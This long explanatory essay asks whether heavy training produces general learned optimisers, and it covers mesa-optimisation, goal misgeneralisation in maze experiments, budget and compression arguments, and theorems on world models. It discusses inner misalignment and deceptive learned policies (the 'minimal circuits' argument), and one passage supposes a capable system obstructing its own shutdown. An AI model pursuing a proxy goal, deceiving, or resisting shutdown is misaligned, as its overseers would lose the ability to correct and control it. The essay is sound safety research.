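# General and task-specific learners under heavy training, and the risk of inner misalignment

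## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a set of tasks and a way to score performance. A training process, usually gradient descent, then sets the weights, which nobody writes by hand, by changing them in many small steps to improve the score. The score depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks with the same score may run quite different algorithms.

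AI safety researchers disagree about which algorithms very heavy training tends to select. It might select a general learner, an algorithm that does well on tasks outside its training by learning or planning while it runs. Or it might select a task-specific solution, made of stored answers or of rules that work only on the training tasks. The difference matters for safety because an algorithm that plans must plan towards a goal, and a high training score does not guarantee that the goal is the one the developers intended.

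### Three ways out of a maze

A network might receive a picture of a maze and output moves. It scores higher in training when it reaches the exit, and every training maze has a green mark on the exit. Several algorithms could earn a high score.

The network could store the turns for each training maze. It could follow a rule of thumb, such as keeping one hand on the wall, which leads to the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected to the outer edge. Or it could search by tracing the corridors in the picture, comparing routes, and taking one that ends at the target. A search needs some description of its target, and "the exit" and "the green mark" fit the training mazes equally well.

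| What the network learned | New maze, exit marked green | New maze, exit unmarked | New maze, green mark in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored turns | Walks into walls | Walks into walls | Walks into walls |
| Hand on the wall | Leaves, if the walls join up | Leaves, if the walls join up | Leaves, if the walls join up |
| Search for the exit | Leaves by a short route | Leaves by a short route | Leaves by a short route |
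| Search for green | Leaves by a short route | Has no target | Takes a short route to the mark and stays inside |

Stored turns would still work in an old maze after someone wiped the mark off, since they never depended on it. Only the search for green stays skilled at mazes after the change but uses that skill to reach the wrong place. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a similar maze in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP to argue that nobody can tell the two searches apart by watching them in training, where they make the same moves.

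*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) records that Hubinger proposed a maze of this kind in 2019. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reward to train a network to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a randomly generated maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the network ignored it and went to the corner. In a second version, the target was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the network went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape, though the training reward did not determine which was correct.

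### Objectives inside and outside the network

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The *base optimiser* is the process, such as gradient descent or natural selection, that selects a learned algorithm by its score. The *base objective* is that score, which may be a loss, a reward, or reproductive fitness.

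Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that rate highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A *learned optimiser* is a learned algorithm that itself searches for, or learns, good outputs at run time. (Their term is "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek prefix they gloss as "below".) Both maze searches qualify, but keeping a hand on the wall doesn't, however many mazes it solves, because it involves no such search or learning.

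A *proxy objective*, such as "reach the green mark", matches the base objective on the training distribution (the range of situations that training covers) but differs from it elsewhere. *Inner misalignment* occurs when a learned optimiser pursues an objective other than the base objective. In outer misalignment, by contrast, the score itself fails to capture what the developers intended. If the developers had wanted the network to explore the maze, rewarding it for leaving would cause outer misalignment, however well the network searched for the exit.

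Hubinger and colleagues put the source of the trouble in two lines. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce, and assume that the learned optimiser finds the best behaviour by its own lights:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{learned}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

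The upper line describes training, and $O_{\text{learned}}$ does not appear in it. Training picks the weights whose behaviour scores best, so the learned objective affects that choice only through behaviour in the situations that training includes.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour alone. It occurs when a network earns low reward in a changed environment but acts capably, as if pursuing some other reward. To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the network takes. One averages over agents pursuing various rewards and gives the path probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The other averages over devices, which are policies with no goal, and gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The network counts as misgeneralising if reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A video of a mouse walking past the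 cheese can therefore be good evidence of goal misgeneralisation. Inner misalignment in the strict sense also requires that a search with its own objective produced the walk, which can only be checked by looking inside the network.

### Where the question came from

People suspected that heavy training could produce optimisers before the current terms existed. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a page on a website that collected explanations of AI alignment, says that if a system is put under enough optimisation pressure, "it can turn into an optimizer or even an intelligence". Its example is natural selection, which produced human brains whose goals no longer reliably track reproductive fitness. The page calls the resulting optimiser a daemon and lists ways to avoid one, including using pressure known to be too weak to produce one and restricting the space of solutions so that it can't contain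 an optimiser. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital page to "probably" 2016 and notes that Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on a mailing list at the end of 2003.

Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because it made the algorithm sound like a person. They also turned the warning into a research question, asking when a learned algorithm will be an optimiser. There is no reason to expect one for a task like tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly by following simple rules, without search. They thought an optimiser more likely where tasks are diverse and where training has a strong *simplicity bias*, a tendency to prefer solutions with short descriptions. They said the conditions were very poorly understood, and did not think that the systems of 2019 produced dangerous learned optimisers.

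Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, went much further in 2022, speculating that a learned optimiser is the natural solution to any sufficiently difficult training objective. Hard domains such as mathematics or the physical world contain many layers of structure, each with its own objects and rules. Past some point, Ruthenis argued, a separate set of heuristics for each layer is less efficient than one procedure for modelling an unfamiliar layer and pursuing goals in it.

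The opposing view is that heavy training on a fixed task produces a better task-specific solution and may not produce anything else. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that extra training data can raise skill at a task without improving generalisation at all, and Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that optimisation pressure sharpens a system's focus on its task.

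### Four kinds of pressure

Part of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "pressure". The Arbital discussion is about the amount of pressure, while Hubinger and colleagues write mostly about variety and compression, and Ruthenis writes about difficulty. A developer can change any one of these while keeping the others fairly constant, and there is no reason to assume that their effects all go in the same direction.

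The *amount of training* is how long the process runs, or how many examples it uses, on a given set of tasks. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a system that received an enormous amount of training on a restricted task. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. It beat top human players, but once the public could play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

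*Task diversity* is the number and variety of distinct tasks or environments. Langosco and colleagues regard some diversity as a precondition for robust skill, since without it reinforcement learning tends to memorise sequences of actions. But environments can vary in some features and not in others. In their maze experiment, the layout varied while the cheese stayed in the same corner, so the network had to become good at mazes but could still learn to head for the corner instead of the cheese.

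*Task difficulty* is how much work a good answer takes. Tic-tac-toe and chess are each a single game with fixed rules, so a layman would call them about equally diverse, but chess is much more difficult. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best chess and Go programs at the time had hand-coded search, and suggest that a network without it might have to learn something similar to play well.

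*Limits on capacity* restrict how much a network can store or compute, and they can encourage or discourage search. A network too small to store the turns for a million mazes needs a shorter method, and a search procedure is short. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could happen even with a single maze, if it were long enough and the preference for short descriptions strong enough. An even smaller network may not have room for a search procedure either. Tight limits on computing time favour ready-made rules, because a search must be run again for every maze.

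### Three things "general" can mean

The word "general" may describe *competence* (the system does well on a wide range of tasks), an *algorithm* (the system learns or plans at run time) or a *motive* (one aim governs what the system does in every context). Because people have all three, it is easy to assume that any system with one also has the others.

Broad competence and run-time search do not have to occur together. Chollet describes a simple table that stores a dense sample of the situations in a video game, with a good action for each, and matches every new situation to its nearest stored neighbour. Given unlimited data, such a table can master any video game without ever planning. A large enough collection of these tables would be competent over a wide range of games without containing a general algorithm. Conversely, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in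 1997, searched through possible moves at run time but was useless outside chess.

A network can also be competent without having a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) tested one of the networks from the cheese experiments, with 3.5 million weights, in mazes unlike those it was trained on. The network went to the cheese in some mazes and walked past it to the top right corner in others. It moved capably in both cases, so "the network's goal" is a poor description of what it had learned.

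A system can have the same motive in every context without being competent or able to plan. A program that always steps towards the nearest patch of green has the same aim in every maze, but it gets stuck in the first dead end. In systems that are already competent, the range of contexts in which a motive applies can change without the system gaining any broad new skill. For example, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that further training on narrowly harmful data can leave language models giving stereotypically evil answers in unrelated settings.

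Even general competence covers only some range of tasks. Chollet distinguishes local generalisation (new cases of a known task) from broad generalisation (unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks) and extreme generalisation (entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones). A network that can leave any maze may be general over mazes but still local on his scale. He makes the same point about people, who are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but do worse than a crude rule at finding the longest.

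### The chain of claims

The case for expecting danger from heavy training runs through four claims:

1. Training pressure favours general algorithms over task-specific solutions.
2. A general algorithm contains an objective.
3. That objective can be a proxy for the base objective.
4. Generality makes a proxy more harmful.

Ruthenis and Chollet disagree about whether pressure favours generality, and the answer may well differ for each kind of pressure. A general algorithm that searches contains an objective almost by definition, because it needs some way to rank the candidates. It is less obvious that a general algorithm that learns must contain one. Many language models pick up a new task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call *in-context learning*. A model can do this by predicting the next word well, which does not by itself require ranking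 plans by their effects on the world. Hubinger and colleagues assume that systems that search have coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having them.

The maze experiments show that a capable network can behave as if it had a proxy objective. How often this happens and whether broader training makes it rarer are separate questions.

In his note *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik, who worked on the 2019 paper with Hubinger, distinguished two ways a system can fail *off-distribution*, that is, in situations unlike those in training. It may simply break, or it may competently achieve the wrong objective. A network that gets lost in a large maze does little damage. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective might obstruct people who tried to shut it down, and Mikulik concluded that for some systems breaking would be the better outcome.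 His comparison covers how bad a failure is, but not how likely it is, and a change in training could make failures worse but less likely. For example, training on mazes that varied in both layout and the location of the cheese would make a network more capable, but would also remove much of the ambiguity that let the corner stand in for the cheese.

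## Theoretical arguments that training favours general algorithms

Several theoretical arguments support the claim that training pressure favours general algorithms over task-specific solutions. They rely on different kinds of pressure, so they sometimes imply different outcomes for the same training run. The most explicit is a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which training has a fixed amount of optimisation that can be used in two ways.

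### A budget for optimisation

The model measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Gradient descent does not literally halve anything, but its bits can be calculated from the fraction of all possible weight settings that score at least as well as the trained network. If that fraction is one in 1,024, training supplied ten bits.

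Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of task instance, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend them on tuning ready-made behaviour, but it must then divide them among the $N$ kinds of instance. Alternatively, it can build an algorithm that does $p$ bits of optimisation of its own at run time. Building this algorithm costs $f(p)$ bits, but it can apply all $p$ bits to whichever instance it meets. The model assumes that training settles on the value of $p$ that puts the most optimisation behind each answer:

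$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \frac{P - f(p)}{N} + p \qquad \text{subject to } f(p) \le P$$

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify $f$. If, for example, $f(p) = p^2$, each extra bit of run-time optimisation takes more optimisation to build than the last. The best value is then $p = N/2$, unless building that much would take more optimisation than is available in total.

| Training budget $P$ | Kinds of instance $N$ | Best $p$ | Tuning per instance | Total per instance |
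|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 9,997.5 | 10,002.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 975 | 1,025 |

With a budget of 1,000 bits, increasing the number of kinds of instance from one to a hundred raises the best $p$ from 0.5 to 31.6, where the run-time optimiser takes the whole budget, with none left for tuning. But at $N = 10$, a hundredfold increase in training leaves the best $p$ at 5. All the extra bits go into tuning, and the share of the work done at run time falls from about 5% to 0.05%.

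This happens because a bit of tuning adds $1/N$ to each answer and a bit of run-time optimisation adds 1, whatever the size of the budget. More training raises $p$ only where the budget was too small to reach the best value. At $N = 100$, for example, $p$ rises from 31.6 to 50 and then stops. In this model, diversity favours run-time optimisation, but more training alone generally does not.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, and some of them could reverse its conclusions. One is that tuning can absorb any number of bits. Real weights have limited capacity. Suppose they can hold at most 1,000 bits of tuned policy at $N = 10$, and that the run-time optimiser does not use any of that capacity. With $P = 1{,}000$, the best $p$ is still 5. With $P = 100{,}000$, tuning can use only 1,000 bits, the other 99,000 go into run-time optimisation,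 and the best $p$ rises to about 315. More training on the same tasks would then strongly favour run-time optimisation, because tuning could not use the extra bits. A limit on computing time works in the opposite direction, since a network that can do only so many calculations per answer has a maximum $p$ that more training cannot raise.

The model also assumes that $f$ does not depend on $N$, on the grounds that optimisation looks much the same in every environment. An early critic of the paper thought this plainly false, because efficient search exploits the structure of its domain, so a searcher has to contain knowledge of that domain. Finding the longest path through a network of roads, for example, is very hard in general but easy if the roads are all one-way and never form a loop. If the effort needed to build a searcher grew in proportion to $N$, with $f(p) = Np^2$, the best $p$ would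 be 0.5 at every level of diversity and the main result would no longer hold. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this effort will vary somewhat, but they expect the model to hold as long as environments differ mainly in how much optimisation they need, rather than in how hard it is to optimise in them.

It is also unclear how to count $N$. A million mazes count as a million instances for a network that stores the turns for each maze, but as one instance for a network that follows the wall, because it applies the same rule in every maze. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ depends on the level at which one divides up the environment. A developer therefore can't infer $N$ from the size of the training set.

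### Short programs

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a simplicity bias could produce a general solver from training on one very long maze. If the maze has 10,000 junctions with two exits each, a stored list of turns takes 10,000 bits. A procedure that finds a path through any maze it is shown takes perhaps a few thousand bits, however long the maze is. A strong enough preference for short descriptions would therefore favour the procedure, even though the network had only met one maze.

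The budget model predicts almost no run-time optimisation in this case, since $N = 1$. The two arguments conflict because the budget model measures training effort, while the compression argument measures the length of the algorithm that training produces.

Compression helps only when a task has structure. Chess has enormously many positions, but one strategy (search guided by rules of thumb) works well across all of them, so a short program can replace a vast list of moves. Compression doesn't help a network that has to learn random labels for random images, because no description of the labels is shorter than a list of them.

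Several features of training push towards simple solutions. Developers often penalise large weights or make parts of a network share weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that a solution that needs only a few of the weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one of them.

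Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the inference that if training favours simple functions, it favours functions with short descriptions. He believes that large networks generalise because gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, a measure of the function's overall size, and a function with a small norm need not have a short description. His example is a network consisting of a single square matrix. Matrices that cannot be inverted are simpler in the sense that they lose information, and each behaviour they produce may take up more of the space of weights than any one invertible matrix does. Yet a randomly chosen matrix is almost certain to be invertible, because there are so many more invertible matrices. The example includes no training data, so it does not settle what training finds, but it does show that a simple behaviour can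 take up more of the space of weights than each of its rivals and still be a very unlikely outcome.

### The cost of running a search

Kolmogorov complexity, the usual formal measure of description length, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, regardless of how long the program takes to run. Vendrov points out that one of the shortest programs for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it at random until it is in order, which would take far too long for all but very short lists. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs much more than computer time.

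Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the numbers in a computation whose size is fixed in advance. Vendrov gives the example of at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search has to fit within those limits, and any resources it uses can't be used to run a better ready-made policy. He concludes that gradient descent may well produce a diffuse collection of rules of thumb, or something else people have no good intuitions about.

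*Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, adds two obstacles specific to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, which puts a hard limit on how many sequential steps it can take for one prediction. Each layer also has its own weights, so a search that evaluates positions five times in a row would need five separately learned copies of its evaluation procedure. Search therefore takes longer to describe in a transformer than in an ordinary program.

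Both obstacles apply to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can reuse the same weights for every word, so the number of steps grows with the length of the text. Hubinger and colleagues argued more generally in 2019 that a network able to store and recall its intermediate results is more likely to become an optimiser. The time that search takes therefore counts most heavily against search inside one pass, and much less against search over many pages of written reasoning.

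Vendrov allows that a simplicity bias could be enough to favour search in randomly generated mazes, where a rule of thumb has few shortcuts to exploit and search is at little disadvantage compared with the alternatives. He also allows that future training methods might bring back the pressure for short descriptions by passing a network's description through a low-bandwidth channel, for example if developers trained it across many machines with slow connections.

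Training might not find a search algorithm even where search would score best. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, and Hubinger and colleagues note that it can reach an algorithm only if performance improves more or less steadily along some path to it. A partial search procedure may be no better than none. For instance, one that generates plans but cannot yet rank them uses extra computation without improving the score. Larger networks may help because they contain more algorithms and more routes between them, but they also have more room for stored answers.

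Critics of the 2019 paper pointed out that search generalises well only if the system knows its options, predicts their consequences accurately and rates those consequences correctly. A system can read the options and consequences almost directly from a picture of a maze. Someone running a company has to work out both, and searching through badly predicted outcomes may produce worse decisions than following a rule of thumb.

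One critic went further and suggested that a large enough bundle of learned rules could reach any level of performance. Another participant replied with a game in which two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string of text, and a standard cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. The first player wins if the scrambled string begins with a 1 after ten turns. Because the function destroys every visible pattern, no rule of thumb shows who is ahead, and a player has to compute the result of each line of play. The critic accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them. The remaining disagreement is about how many useful patterns real tasks contain, which theory alone cannot establish.

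### Search that accepts any goal

Wentworth replied to Vendrov in August 2022 that critics wrongly pictured search as a program that lists complete plans and discards the bad ones, which is wasteful. A person planning a trip to the grocery shop instead looks for a gap in the calendar, chooses a shop near wherever they will be at that time, and leaves details such as the exact route until later.

Wentworth uses *general-purpose search* to mean any process that takes in a goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. Its important property is that the same procedure works for different goals. He gives two reasons to expect training to produce such a process.

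The first argument is that even a system with a single final goal has a use for search that can take other goals, because such search can also solve its subproblems. For example, a program can start looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by looking for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem. A search procedure that accepts any destination can call itself on each part of the journey, whereas one with Seattle built in would need separate machinery for every intermediate stop.

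The second reason is that the rules of thumb that make search fast usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with little free time can plan a holiday, a meeting or a trip to the cinema faster by checking their calendar first. A system can find some of these rules by a general method, which is to drop most of the constraints and solve the easier problem first. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in choosing which passages to try first. A system that handles many goals in one environment can therefore use the same rules across them, and Wentworth argues that a bias towards compact solutions will favour a few general parts over many specialised ones.

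In the discussion under Vendrov's post, much of the disagreement was about the word "search". Vendrov uses it for processes that evaluate many candidates before returning the best, while Wentworth uses it for anything that solves a broad class of problems, however few candidates it evaluates. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, calculates the answer directly without trying alternatives. Vendrov thought it strange to call that a search, although it fits Wentworth's description of something that takes in a problem and returns a solution. Another participant complained that Wentworth's definition seemed to include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

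Vendrov's objection is somewhat weaker under the broader definition, since a general problem-solver need not use its limited compute to list plans. But the broader definition also leaves more to prove. Wentworth shows that efficient general-purpose search is possible and would be useful. His claim that training produces it still depends on the bias towards compactness, which Vendrov disputes, and on the tasks being varied enough for a general algorithm to be an advantage.

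A learned system might also lack the clean division Wentworth describes between a goal and a procedure for achieving it. One critic of the 2019 paper thought it plausible that trained systems would have broad abilities, usable in fairly new domains, without any single identifiable objective. People seem to be like that, and many change their aims over a lifetime.

### Many rulesets and one reward

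Thane Ruthenis argues that difficult domains reward a general method for handling unfamiliar layers of structure. The argument starts from a simpler case. Suppose a network has to play a thousand games with different rules. It could learn a separate set of tricks for each game and cues for telling the games apart, but this takes more memory as the number of games grows. All the sets of tricks win under the given rules, so a compact replacement is a single procedure that takes in a game's rules and works out how to win.

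Ruthenis then argues that a single hard domain resembles a thousand games, except that the system isn't given a list of them. A mathematician who starts from the axioms of set theory soon stops thinking in those terms and treats a function such as the cosine as an object with its own properties. A system that works up through such layers of abstraction can't know in advance which rules it will need, so it can't start with tricks for all of them.

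On this account, difficulty has the same effect as diversity because a hard enough task contains many different tasks. That would explain how heavy training on one subject could produce a general learner. But Ruthenis supports this step with analogies rather than a calculation, and builds generality into the definition of an optimiser, as something that can learn the rules of effectively any environment and perform well in it. One reader objected that generality must trade off against efficiency, so no system could maximise both. Another asked why a system that only did arithmetic on a calculator's buttons would acquire wider abilities. Ruthenis conceded that "calculator" had been a figure of speech for a general theorem-prover, which may need to invent new fields of mathematics to do its job.

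Ruthenis's more important concession, made in the argument itself, is that a network learns only the concepts it needs to score well. If developers test it on a narrow task within a broad domain, it will fit itself to that task. The example is a network that learned CoinRun, a platform game with varied levels but fixed rules. Researchers who looked inside found a few recognisable detectors for coins, enemies and obstacles, all in one layer, and little else they could interpret. Since the rules never changed, the network did not need a general way of handling rules. The argument therefore holds only if the task contains many layers and the test covers them, so a hard task with a narrow test may not be enough.

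Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a related case in *Reward is enough*. They propose that maximising a single reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most of the abilities people associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried food and take account of other squirrels. Nobody has to specify these abilities separately, because the environment makes each one useful for getting food.

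Here too, whether reward favours general abilities depends mostly on the environment. An agent that maximises reward at tic-tac-toe gains nothing from further abilities. The hypothesis also describes what an agent needs to obtain a great deal of reward, but Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how efficiently an agent would learn it. If several specialised mechanisms would earn the same reward as one general mechanism, reward alone does not favour either option.

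### The smallest circuit

Even if short descriptions favour optimisers, pressure for efficient computation might rule them out. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, posed this mathematically in *Open question* (2018), asking whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", the older word for a learned optimiser with aims of its own. A boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates that turns input bits into output bits.

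His intuition was that it could not. Suppose a circuit predicts someone's behaviour accurately only because it has worked out that accurate prediction serves its own purposes. Part of the circuit then decides whether to predict well, and during training the answer is always yes. Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that predicts equally well, so the original circuit was not the smallest.

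This argument is hard to turn into a proof because the unnecessary reasoning could be entangled with the useful parts or even encrypted. No efficient method could then find and remove it, although a smaller circuit might still exist. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless included a stronger version in their 2019 paper, as a speculative conjecture that neither the circuit with the fewest gates nor the one with the shortest chain of gates can be a learned optimiser of any kind.

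Three months later, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued for the opposite conclusion. His argument concerns circuits that have to solve many learning problems, such as classifying an image after seeing a set of labelled examples. It has three steps:

1. For a large enough family of such problems, the smallest circuit that does well on average is one that learns a policy from the examples and then runs it.
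2. On at least one problem in the family, the policy it learns behaves deceptively.
3. One can merge the whole family into a single task that begins by drawing one of the problems at random. The smallest circuit for the merged task is the same circuit, so there is a task whose smallest circuit can behave deceptively.

The argument works because the fastest way to learn a policy does not necessarily produce the fastest policy. Pressure for efficiency removes waste from the learning procedure, but that procedure need not put the same pressure on the policies it learns.

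The third step is sound but adds little to the argument. As a commenter observed, it never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any other property could take its place. The argument depends on the first step's assumption that the smallest circuit would learn. A sceptic replied that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write down a good policy directly, whereas the smallest circuit is by definition the best one available, so it could have good policies built in and choose among them. Hubinger argues that stored policies take up more room with every additional problem, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so a circuit that learns must eventually be smaller. Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function is a plausible example, since it is hard to see how stored answers could beat a procedure that simply goes downhill.

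If that is right, the conjecture fails because of the number of different problems, which is also why the budget model favours run-time optimisation. The result has limited bearing on real networks, because their training does not search for the smallest circuit. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) notes that a preference for speed never acts alone in practice, because training a neural network always adds some preference for simplicity. Christiano had said much the same about his own question, which he valued mainly as a way to develop better concepts.

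### What a general agent must contain

More recent work instead starts with an agent that is already general and examines what it must contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent capable enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and an agent can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to a given next state with a fixed probability $q$. A goal may be a single condition, such as reaching a certain state, or a sequence of conditions, and its depth $n$ is the length of the sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. An agent with a low failure rate is therefore general across goals in this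 environment, but it need not work in any other.

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. The agent may press a red button and then has to get through the door on at most $k$ of $n$ pushes, or it may press a blue button and then has to get through on more than $k$. A capable agent presses the button with the better odds. When $k$ is low it chooses blue, when $k$ is high it chooses red, and the point at which it switches reveals roughly how often the door opens. The resulting estimate $\hat q$ satisfies

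$$|\hat q - q| \le \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a door that opens half the time and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the estimate is within 0.24 of the truth at depth 11 and within about 0.07 at depth 101. With a 90% failure rate, the estimate is still within about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 1,001. An agent must therefore know its environment more accurately as it gets better at goals with many steps.

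Agents that are good only at goals they must achieve with their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is optimal.

They also tried the method on an agent in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to it. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

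Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be trained to generalise to long tasks without learning a model of the world. Their theorem is a strong result, but it doesn't show that training favours general algorithms, because it applies only to agents that are already general and doesn't address how often training produces them. A network that stores the turns of its training mazes isn't general, and the theorem doesn't imply that further training would make it so.

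The theorem also doesn't establish which algorithm a general agent runs. A much larger version of Chollet's table of stored actions, with an entry for every combination of goal and history, would satisfy the condition, and an observer could extract accurate probabilities from it by offering it bets. Its entries would determine a world model, but it would never predict or plan anything. Richens and colleagues likewise say they prove that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it for planning.

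Several papers extended the result in 2026. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the result still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and for agents that cannot see the true state of their environment. He also shows that the proof needs only goals with two alternatives, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must be good at.

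Cifuentes's proof for partly hidden environments shows how little planning the theorem requires. The agent only has to choose its first action correctly. After that, it can achieve the best possible success rate on the relevant goals by moving at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually try the door often enough. An agent could therefore know the odds perfectly and pass every test in the proof while being unable to navigate. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

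*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with a requirement that it do well on average. The argument depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's success rate. If one side of a bet has a 90% chance of success and the other 10%, an agent that loses at most 5% of the best possible success rate can choose the wrong side no more than about 6% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent could choose the wrong side every time and lose only 4%. Good performance therefore requires an agent to represent the distinctions that matter to its score, but not the others. Nayebi concludes that different families of tasks select for different internal structure, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. This is a precise version of Ruthenis's concession about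 narrow tests.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that is not told which task it faces. The agent has to infer the task from what has happened so far, so any knowledge that distinguishes the tasks must be in its memory.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether agents as general as the original theorem assumes can exist. They consider agents that choose actions from only the current state and goal, and prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, its failure rate will exceed any given level below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 1% worse than an optimal agent at a step it must repeat 500 times has less than 1% of the optimal agent's success rate.

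They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. For the door that opens half the time, if an agent has a 5% failure rate on such goals up to depth 49, its implied estimate must be within 0.025 of the true probability, compared with about 0.10 under the original bound. The certificate requires the true probability for comparison, so it is a way to audit an agent in a known environment. It is also consistent with a capable agent knowing some parts of its world very well and others hardly at all. A general agent in this sense is a collection of competences, and the theorems do not determine whether one algorithm or many produce them.

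### Keeping the tasks narrow

If diverse tasks favour learned optimisers, developers might avoid such optimisers by restricting what each system trains on. Hubinger and colleagues, following Drexler, suggest building many separate services that together do what a single general system would. In the budget model, this keeps $N$ small for each service. With $P = 1{,}000$ and the same cost function as before, dividing 100 kinds of instance among ten networks with a full budget each lowers the best $p$ from 31.6 to 5 in every network. It also raises the total optimisation behind each answer from 31.6 to 102.5 bits, but requires ten times the total training budget.

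The other arguments are less encouraging. If a strong preference for short descriptions can produce a general solver from training on one long maze, a narrow training set does not rule out a general algorithm. If Ruthenis is right about difficulty, a service that proves hard theorems may need a general method even though it does only mathematics. Ruthenis accepts that a thousand specialist systems and a manager to choose between them would not generalise to a new game, but thinks people will therefore prefer a single system, which might learn the new game without further training.

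It can also be hard to tell whether a task is narrow. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may be especially likely to produce optimisers, because people often act as optimisers. A system that can reason about how someone pursues a goal may be able to reuse the same machinery to pursue a goal itself. Next-word prediction is a single task with a single score, but it involves predicting people, because they wrote most of the text, and the text covers almost everything they do.

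## What natural selection shows about general and specialised minds

People who expect heavy training to produce general learners often cite human evolution as a case where this seems to have happened. Natural selection, whose base objective is reproductive fitness, favoured intelligence only insofar as it increased fitness. Yet it produced humans, who learn and plan across tasks that none of their ancestors faced.

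The argument also concerns goals. People want food, sex and status because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants. Few people want to maximise the number of copies of their genes, and many use contraception to enjoy sex without having children. By analogy, training an AI hard on a score might produce a general learner that pursues a proxy for the score instead of the score itself.

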